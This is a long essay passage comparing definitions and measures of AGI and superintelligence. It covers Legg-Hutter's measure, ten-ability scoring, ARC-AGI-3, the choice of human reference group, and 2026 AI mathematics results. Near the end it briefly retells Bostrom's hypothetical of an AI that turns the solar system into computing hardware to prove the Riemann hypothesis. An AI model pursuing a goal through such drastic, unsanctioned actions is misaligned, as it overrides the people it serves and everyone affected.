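The limit on total reward determines how patient an agent is expected to be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads after 100 rounds, with about 90 to the explorer's 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads with 936 to about 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but somebody has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with nothing to adjust, so they required each environment's rewards to reflect its own weighting of early and late success.

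The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated rule, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. On an intelligence test, 58 would be a wrong answer. Because the formula gives simple environments more weight, agents that expect simple patterns score higher.

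For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Environment A (1/2) | Environment B (1/4) | Environment C (1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Good specialist in A | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Perfect specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

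The perfect specialist in A beats the generalist, although it is useless in two of the three environments. The good specialist in A gets the same score as the generalist. You can't tell from a score of 0.4375 alone whether an agent does one thing well or everything moderately, because the formula combines breadth and depth in a single number.

Real specialists usually do much worse than the one in A, because people build them for complicated tasks. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which would collect nearly all the reward available in chess and very little anywhere else. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add only 2^(−1000) to the total. They rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought reward and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. This ranking agrees with most people's idea of generality, since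 engineers would have to modify Deep Blue if the rules of chess changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

The measure's main weakness is that nobody can calculate it. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so K can only be estimated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this made it hard to build a practical test.

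Complexity also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable language. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024. If a new language swapped the complexities of A and C in the example, the perfect specialist in A would see its score fall from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

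*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. There is also a practical reason to doubt this weighting, because the formula gives almost no weight to enormously complex work such as nursing a patient or running a school, which is much of what people hope or fear a general AI could do.

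### Ten abilities from human testing

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the infinite set of environments with a list of ten abilities. *A Definition of AGI* says that an AGI must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests draw on. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of test results by looking for groups of tests that the same people tend to do well on. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below that, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

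Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
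| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reordering it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a user's preferences later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Following speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
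| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without fixing a set of questions, so anyone can run the tests by hand and developers have no answer key to train on. But two testers may get different results for the same system.

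The figure of 57% is out of date, because it is the score of GPT-5, a model from the summer of 2025. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI and its rivals had released several generations of models since. Early in 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that a perfect score would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

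Adding up ten scores means that strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would get 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, but it could not learn a new job because it would forget each day's lessons. Using the lowest of the ten scores as the total would expose this gap but hide any progress in the other abilities. This system, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would all get zero, even though GPT-4 had zeros for four abilities and GPT-5 for only one.

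Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a rule between the two. One candidate is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, but otherwise every ability counts. He proposed averaging the results of a range of such rules, from the ordinary average to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean, and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

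These results are less reliable than they look. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but one of the scores is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. He gets 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would have given a different result. He also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a separate set of reasoning puzzles better than the ordinary average does. That is weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect two tests of different things to give the same percentage.

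His objection to the average is still a good one. In his example, if GPT-5 scored 30% of the available marks for memory storage and stayed the same at everything else, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Most people would probably agree that the improvement in memory is worth more than three points.

The list of abilities matters as much as the rule for adding them up. Aguilera Briones credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their categories from a theory they cannot rewrite to suit themselves, but notes that they still chose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions for testing memory. They count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, although one well-known version of the theory treats them as one. If the two were merged and the resulting nine abilities weighted equally,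 GPT-5 would score about 61%. Testers also have to decide whether a system that saves notes in a file and rereads them has a long-term memory. If it does, GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories may be largely due to its harness.

### Learning a new skill in few moves

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by what a system can already do, because enough examples can produce skill at many tasks without any ability to cope with a new one. Go programs, for instance, became superhuman largely by learning from huge numbers of games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, taking into account what the learner knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were. If two people with the same background reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after 100 hours of lessons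 and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chollet's definition.

Chollet published a test called ARC-AGI-1 with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers should not help. A harder version followed in 2025. But *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says that developers' models had by then probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. The puzzles normally use those colours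 for those numbers, but nobody had told the model so in that test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by experimenting and then plan a way to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, and rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block each other. The designers also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

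The score for a level compares the number of actions that the AI takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The formula caps the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

This score also combines how much of a game an AI completes with how few actions it takes. An AI that completes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the game. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Chollet's definition implies this ranking, but a user who needs a job finished would probably prefer the AI that completed the game.

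The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one without training, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. One person might well fail several games, so an AI with a perfect score would do better than a typical tester.

For its official ranking, the foundation gives every model the same short instructions and no harness written for these games, so that the test stays about learning. It had found that such a harness could produce very misleading results. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, while in another game it scored 0% either way. The people who wrote the harness had solved part of the first game for the model.

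ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that no leading model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. By this measure, AI went from almost no ability to learn unfamiliar games to roughly human efficiency in about six months.

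It is harder to say how much that tells us about breadth. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, but ARC-AGI-3 samples only one kind of skill. Its organisers warned that a full score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains. Learning to handle angry customers is different, since customers vary and actions can't be undone.

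Counting only actions also leaves out most of what an AI uses. A model can write pages of reasoning before each move without affecting its score, and the formula doesn't include the text it read in training. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. On his view, an AI that learned a game in as few moves as a child would still be a much less efficient learner than the child. Chollet's definition addresses this objection by including prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3's only way of accounting for prior knowledge is to use unusual games meant to make it useless.

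### Generality in degrees

All these measures allow for degrees of generality, as does the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed in place of the two columns of the "Levels of AGI" matrix. Their scale runs from agents built for specific tasks to agents that can shift between different domains. In the middle are agents that can plan and act towards a goal over several rounds, and towards the top are agents that do things nobody specified in advance. An agent that can move between many jobs could replace more human labour than one confined to a single job, even if neither counts as general in the matrix.

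However, some of the criteria on this scale seem to measure properties other than breadth. Planning over several rounds, for example, is closer to depth or independence. A chess program plans over many rounds but only plays chess, while a chatbot that answers questions on every school subject may never plan anything. A scale that measured only breadth would count the kinds of task a system does to a stated standard.

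Treating generality as a matter of degree also leaves open where AGI starts. Todd accepts that any line on a continuous scale is arbitrary, but thinks the human level is a natural place to draw it, because an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while one that could do nearly everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce. That is a good reason to be interested in the human level, but it doesn't settle how much of the human range an AI has to cover to count as AGI.

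### Were chatbots already general in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim in September 2026, telling Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Like Aguirre, he thinks that a system learns much more than grammar by learning to predict text, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they could barely write.

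Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess, do mathematics and compose music, so language seems to be one of several separate abilities in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, does not look general on the measures described above. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 27%, with zeros for reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that language models which answer without a separate reasoning stage still did badly on Chollet's original grid puzzles in 2026. The foundation suggests that models seem broad because they do well where their training covered the subject and where a computer could check their answers during training. Such a system might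 have thousands of separate skills but little ability to learn new ones. The foundation wrote this before Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which are hard to explain by subject knowledge.

None of this refutes Agüera y Arcas, because he never said that the models of 2023 matched people. His claim is about range at a low standard, but he still needs some standard. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA could respond to any sentence that someone typed, and nobody thinks it was an AGI. GPT-4 differs from ELIZA in that its replies were often correct and useful rather than empty, but that is a judgement about depth. GPT-4 was general across most things that people do with text if the standard is "often useful", but not if the standard is the reliability of an ordinary professional.

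Some objections to calling today's models AGI are about depth rather than breadth. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. An AI that could do everything one accomplished researcher can do would be very general. His complaint about creativity may be right, but it concerns how well the system does one important kind of work.

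### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the question rests on a mistake. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't think of the problems we can't handle: "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (Fast Company, 2025). People play chess badly compared with machines, he said, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

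Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks roughly the same is true of the large neural networks behind today's AI. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

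Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 that even if the brain could calculate anything given unlimited time and memory, people have neither and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, who is brilliant compared with other people but not compared with an ordinary chess program.

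The claim that brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks is correct. Consider a rule that answers yes or no based on 100 true-or-false facts. There are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of facts, and most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one would be to store about 10³⁰ separate answers. No brain could do that, and neither could any computer people could build. If being general required it, nothing could be general and the word would be useless. Legg and Hutter kept most such problems from dominating their measure by giving complex environments very little weight, since an agent has almost nothing to learn from an environment without patterns.

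Chess is a better example for LeCun, because its rules are short and machines have shown that much better play is possible. But people can learn chess, as well as bridge, plumbing and Portuguese. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human ability at chess has limited depth, which is compatible with enormous breadth. LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether "general" should mean broad compared with everything that could be calculated, or broad compared with the other minds and machines we know of. The second meaning is more useful for a label that people apply to real systems.

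Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, much as Chollet would, but without using human performance as the target. They expect the best results from specialised systems, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But the new term still requires as much breadth as most definitions of AGI, since it covers any task humans can do, and they leave open which tasks outside the human range count as useful.

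Hassabis does not think a general design is enough for AGI. In January 2026, a month after the exchange, he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). A design that could in principle learn anything may still produce a system with large gaps in practice, and tests can detect only those gaps.

### Do physical tasks count?

Morris and colleagues confine the general column of their matrix to non-physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on, of which they excluded six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. They want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. This seems fair up to a point, since a person who becomes paralysed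 does not become less intelligent, and an AI should not lose marks for lacking a robot body.

However, catching a ball takes a lot of calculation as well as a hand. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is harder for computers than playing chess, although people walk without effort. We overlook the difficulty because our brains evolved to handle it. If moving around a cluttered room is one of the hardest things a brain does, a test of the mind that omits it misses a large part of what minds are for. Hendrycks and colleagues do not follow their own rule entirely, since their speed tests include moving a pointer quickly and accurately across a screen.

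*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality by averaging four cognitive abilities (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) and giving physical skill as much weight as all four together. A chatbot that scored 90% on each of the four and had no physical skill would get 45% for generality. It would get 72% if physical skill were a fifth ability with the same weight as the others, and 90% if physical skill didn't count. The case for giving physical skill half the weight rests on evidence that the body plays a central part in human thought. That may be a good reason to include physical skill, but it doesn't establish how much weight it should get.

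Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a simpler test, in which a machine enters a random kitchen and tries to make a cup of coffee. It has to find the mugs, work out how the coffee maker operates and cope with whatever is missing, so the test measures learning in an unfamiliar place as well as movement. A machine could still fail because its gripper is clumsy, but testers could allow for this by comparing its results with those of a person operating the same robot remotely. The gripper would hold both back equally, so any difference in the results would mostly reflect the difference between their minds.

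## Better than which humans, and where does AGI end and ASI begin?

The claim that a system has reached "human level" has no meaning until the person making it names a reference group, the people whose results they are comparing with the system's. For example, if we compare a kitchen robot with a person operating it remotely, the result depends on which person we choose. A surgeon who works through robotic arms every day would make coffee much sooner than someone who has never touched the controls.

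### One letter from Polish to Japanese

Suppose a system translates a business letter from Polish into Japanese. A reader can tell what the letter is about, but two sentences are wrong and the tone is rude. The system does far better than the median adult, who knows neither language and couldn't translate the letter at all, but worse than the median translator, who would get both the meaning and the tone right.

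| Reference group | How the weak translation compares | What a system must do to win |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | Beats nearly everyone | Produce anything usable |
| Median skilled adult | Loses | Translate better than half of the people who can do the job |
| Top 1% of skilled adults | Loses badly | Outdo the translators whom publishers hire for difficult novels |
| Best living expert | Loses badly | Beat one particular person, whom the testers first have to find |
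| Humanity working together | Loses badly | Beat a large team of translators, editors and subject experts |

If one adult in 50,000 can translate Polish into Japanese at all, any usable translation is better than what 99.998% of adults could produce. A company could truthfully advertise that figure even if the same translation were better than the work of only 10% of professional translators.

Comparing a system with all adults also makes breadth easy to achieve. Few adults can read an X-ray, draft a patent or prove a theorem, so a system that does a little of everything beats the median adult at most specialist work. Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, but someone still has to decide who has it. For translating contracts, the comparison group could be everyone who grew up speaking both languages, or only professional translators.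 Many people in the first group have never translated a contract, so a system could rank in the top half of that group and the bottom tenth of professionals.

Reference groups also change over time. Wilks mentions the Flynn effect, the finding that people keep getting better at IQ tests, so psychologists have to recalibrate them, though he adds that many researchers dispute the effect. Tools change the comparison more quickly. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a test should have AI tools. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with someone driving without modern safety aids would not be a very informative test of whether the car is safe enough. Similarly, translators who start from a machine's draft are harder to beat than translators with a dictionary, and increasingly so as the machine improves.

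The top of the scale is difficult to test. If a system beats 100 translators chosen at random, testers can be 95% confident only that it is better than about 97% of translators, because a system at the 97th percentile would beat all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). To show with the same confidence that it is better than 99%, they would need about 300 translators. No sample could show that it is better than all of them. Sampling is unnecessary in chess, because tournaments identify the best players. It is also unnecessary for famous unsolved problems in mathematics, because whoever solves one has done something that everyone else who tried had failed to do.

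### Where different definitions put ASI

Morris and colleagues require an ASI to outperform 100% of humans at a wide range of tasks. This standard compares the system with individuals rather than teams. The system has to beat the best translator at translating and the best chess player at chess, which no single person could do, but it could still be worse at running a hospital than the staff of a good hospital working together.

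Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills no human has, such as reading thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would outperform everyone at these even if it was bad at them. That seems a weak test of depth, just as beating the median adult at Polish-to-Japanese translation is, because the humans in the comparison can't do the task.

Aguirre puts the line much higher. Because his "full" AGI already matches top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, he reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Such systems could replace companies, nations or even civilisation, whereas an AGI would replace individuals. As a bare minimum, he asks readers to picture many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

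In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among its backers. The statement does not define superintelligence, but a short introduction above it describes many AI companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

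This wording requires a system to outperform humans by a clear margin and across a broader range than "most tasks". But "all humans" could mean each person separately, which is close to Morris and colleagues' standard, or everyone working together, which is close to Aguirre's. Bloomberg paraphrased superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which omits the condition about breadth.

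| Definition | Whom the system must beat | On how many tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual | Most | Any margin |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Aguirre | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far |

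A system could be slightly better than the best living expert at 95% of cognitive tasks and as good as an ordinary professional at the rest. Four sources could agree on all its test results and still disagree about whether it is an ASI. Morris and colleagues would probably call it one. It would fail the definitions of Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute because its margin is too small. Aguirre would not call it superintelligent either, and he might not even call it a full AGI if he applied "essentially all" strictly.

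Comparing a system with an organisation is also difficult because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. One copy may lose to a law firm that a thousand copies would beat. Anyone making this comparison therefore has to say how many copies count as one system, and how much time and money each side gets.

### Faster, more or better

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which differ in what the system is better at. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

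A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, says Bostrom requires its overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, which rules out existing companies. It would be best at jobs that its members can divide among themselves. For example, a thousand average translators could translate an encyclopedia quickly, but they would not necessarily translate a poem better than one of them alone.

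A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

The distinction between quality and speed matters when deciding what people can actually do, though it may not matter to a mathematician thinking about what is computable. A person with enough paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand, so in principle people can solve any problem that a computer can. But Aguirre estimates that a model needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second to match the speed at which people process text. Even at the lower figure, a person doing one operation every five seconds would need about 160 million years to complete one second of the model's work.

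Wilks doubts that speed has much to do with intelligence. He argues that recognising patterns depends on efficient ways of storing and finding information, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by running enough processors in parallel. He is right that a faster program may be no cleverer, but parallel work cannot replace speed in every task. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

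Doing human work faster counts as depth only if time is part of the task. A trial interpreter who takes an hour over each sentence has not done the job, however accurate the sentences are. A publisher who orders a translated novel mostly cares about the finished text, so a machine that matches the median translator's quality in a minute still has only the median translator's depth. A lower price doesn't add depth either, although it may well decide who gets the work.

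Speed can also lead to greater depth. The machine could use the time it saves to write fifty versions of a difficult passage and choose the best, if it can tell which is best. When Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did his own work faster, he was describing a system with about the same depth as his at those tasks. Whether the extra speed makes it better than Goertzel depends on how it uses the time it saves.

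### The mathematics of 2026

The clearest evidence of depth beyond any individual comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood group. Where these points lie determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given limit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the points satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

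On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers.

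It was one of several such results. In September an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, as Scientific American reported. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best fast method known always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

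These results surprised people who should have been good at predicting them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

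An open problem comes close to testing a system against humanity working together, since mathematicians had been building on each other's attempts at this one for 167 years. But Claude worked with an expert, Alpöge. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reproduces a news report, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The result therefore doesn't show what either could have done alone.

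It is also unclear whether the proof shows superhuman quality or superhuman speed. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, a Polish newspaper report, says that Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a more general version of the hypothesis and planned to continue for another year. After Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the points lie. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had reported problems in the argument. If his approach can be made to work, a person was perhaps a year or two behind Claude. If it can't, there is a stronger case that Claude did something no living mathematician could do, although the lack of a human proof would not show that nobody could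 have found one.

### Ordinary professional work

Systems with this much depth in mathematics still trail professionals at many jobs people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark has 240 projects, together worth over $140,000 and representing more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent succeeds only if it completes the whole project to the standard a client would expect of a paid professional.

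When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240. The next-best system, Opus 4.8, succeeded on 8.3%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the current figure is probably higher.

Epoch AI, a research group, has more recently tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the marks under the standards Epoch applies to its employees. AI had failed every task in one researcher's earlier attempt to automate his job. The 65% is a share of the requirements, and many managers would send back a report that met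 two-thirds of them. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

These tests use ordinary professionals as the reference group, a much lower standard than the best living expert. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, uses a similar standard, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. From a single request, it worked out how to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. But he found important areas where it fell well behind people.

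OpenAI's Noam Brown said of GPT-6.2 Astra that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Astra is very intelligent but rates its wisdom as very low, because it can solve extremely hard problems and then misjudge what the user wanted. They could both be right, but Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, so on Mowshowitz's account Astra would not qualify even if it were better at mathematics than any human.

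### Do superhuman results in several fields mean that ASI is close?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an alarming sign. Understanding AI quotes him calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People had named this test in advance, so he did not choose it after seeing the result. But the hypothesis became a symbol of dangerous AI partly through Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude found its proof without doing anything like that. Bostrom's story is a warning about what an AI might do to achieve a goal, and it gives no reason to think that only a superintelligence could find the proof.

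A better argument starts from Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but he argues that each could eventually create the others and so indirectly do whatever the others can. The same might be true of a system that is superhuman only at mathematics and programming. Improving an AI model involves a lot of both, so such a system could help build a successor without its weaknesses. Claude is also a general-purpose model, unlike Deep Blue, whose victory at chess gave little reason to expect progress at anything else.

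Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because Lean rejects any proof with a mistake, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and get certain confirmation when one works. No program can check a marketing plan in the same way. Understanding AI suggests that future models could solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's results are consistent with this, since the leading models still fell short of an employee's standard in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brilliance at proofs may not be enough to improve AI if that also depends on judgements nobody can check automatically, such as which experiment is worth running.

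The second side is right about classification, because every definition of ASI in the table above requires at least most tasks, and superhuman results in a handful of fields fall far short of that. The first side's forecast has more in its favour. The Remote Labor Index has no automatic checker for a good animation or floor plan, yet the best score on it rose more than sixfold in less than a year. If such scores keep rising, it will be hard to maintain that the depth seen in mathematics cannot spread to other fields. If they level off while AI goes on proving theorems, the sceptics will have been right that mathematics is a special case.

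### Is the human level arbitrary?

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". The early AGI researchers expected machines to go past it because they saw no reason to think that humans were the pinnacle of intelligence. The record so far supports them. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the world champion's level, and Claude went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in about three months. But human ability covers a wide range, and a system can take a long time to cross it. In Polish-to-Japanese translation, that range runs from people who can't translate a word to the best translator alive.

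The human level also matters for reasons unrelated to machine design, such as Todd's point about the workforce. But employers don't need a system to match the median professional before they use it. A company that only wants the gist of a Polish letter may prefer a free translation with two mistakes to a perfect one for $100. The level at which machines start to replace people therefore depends on price and on how much mistakes matter, and it will often be below the median professional.

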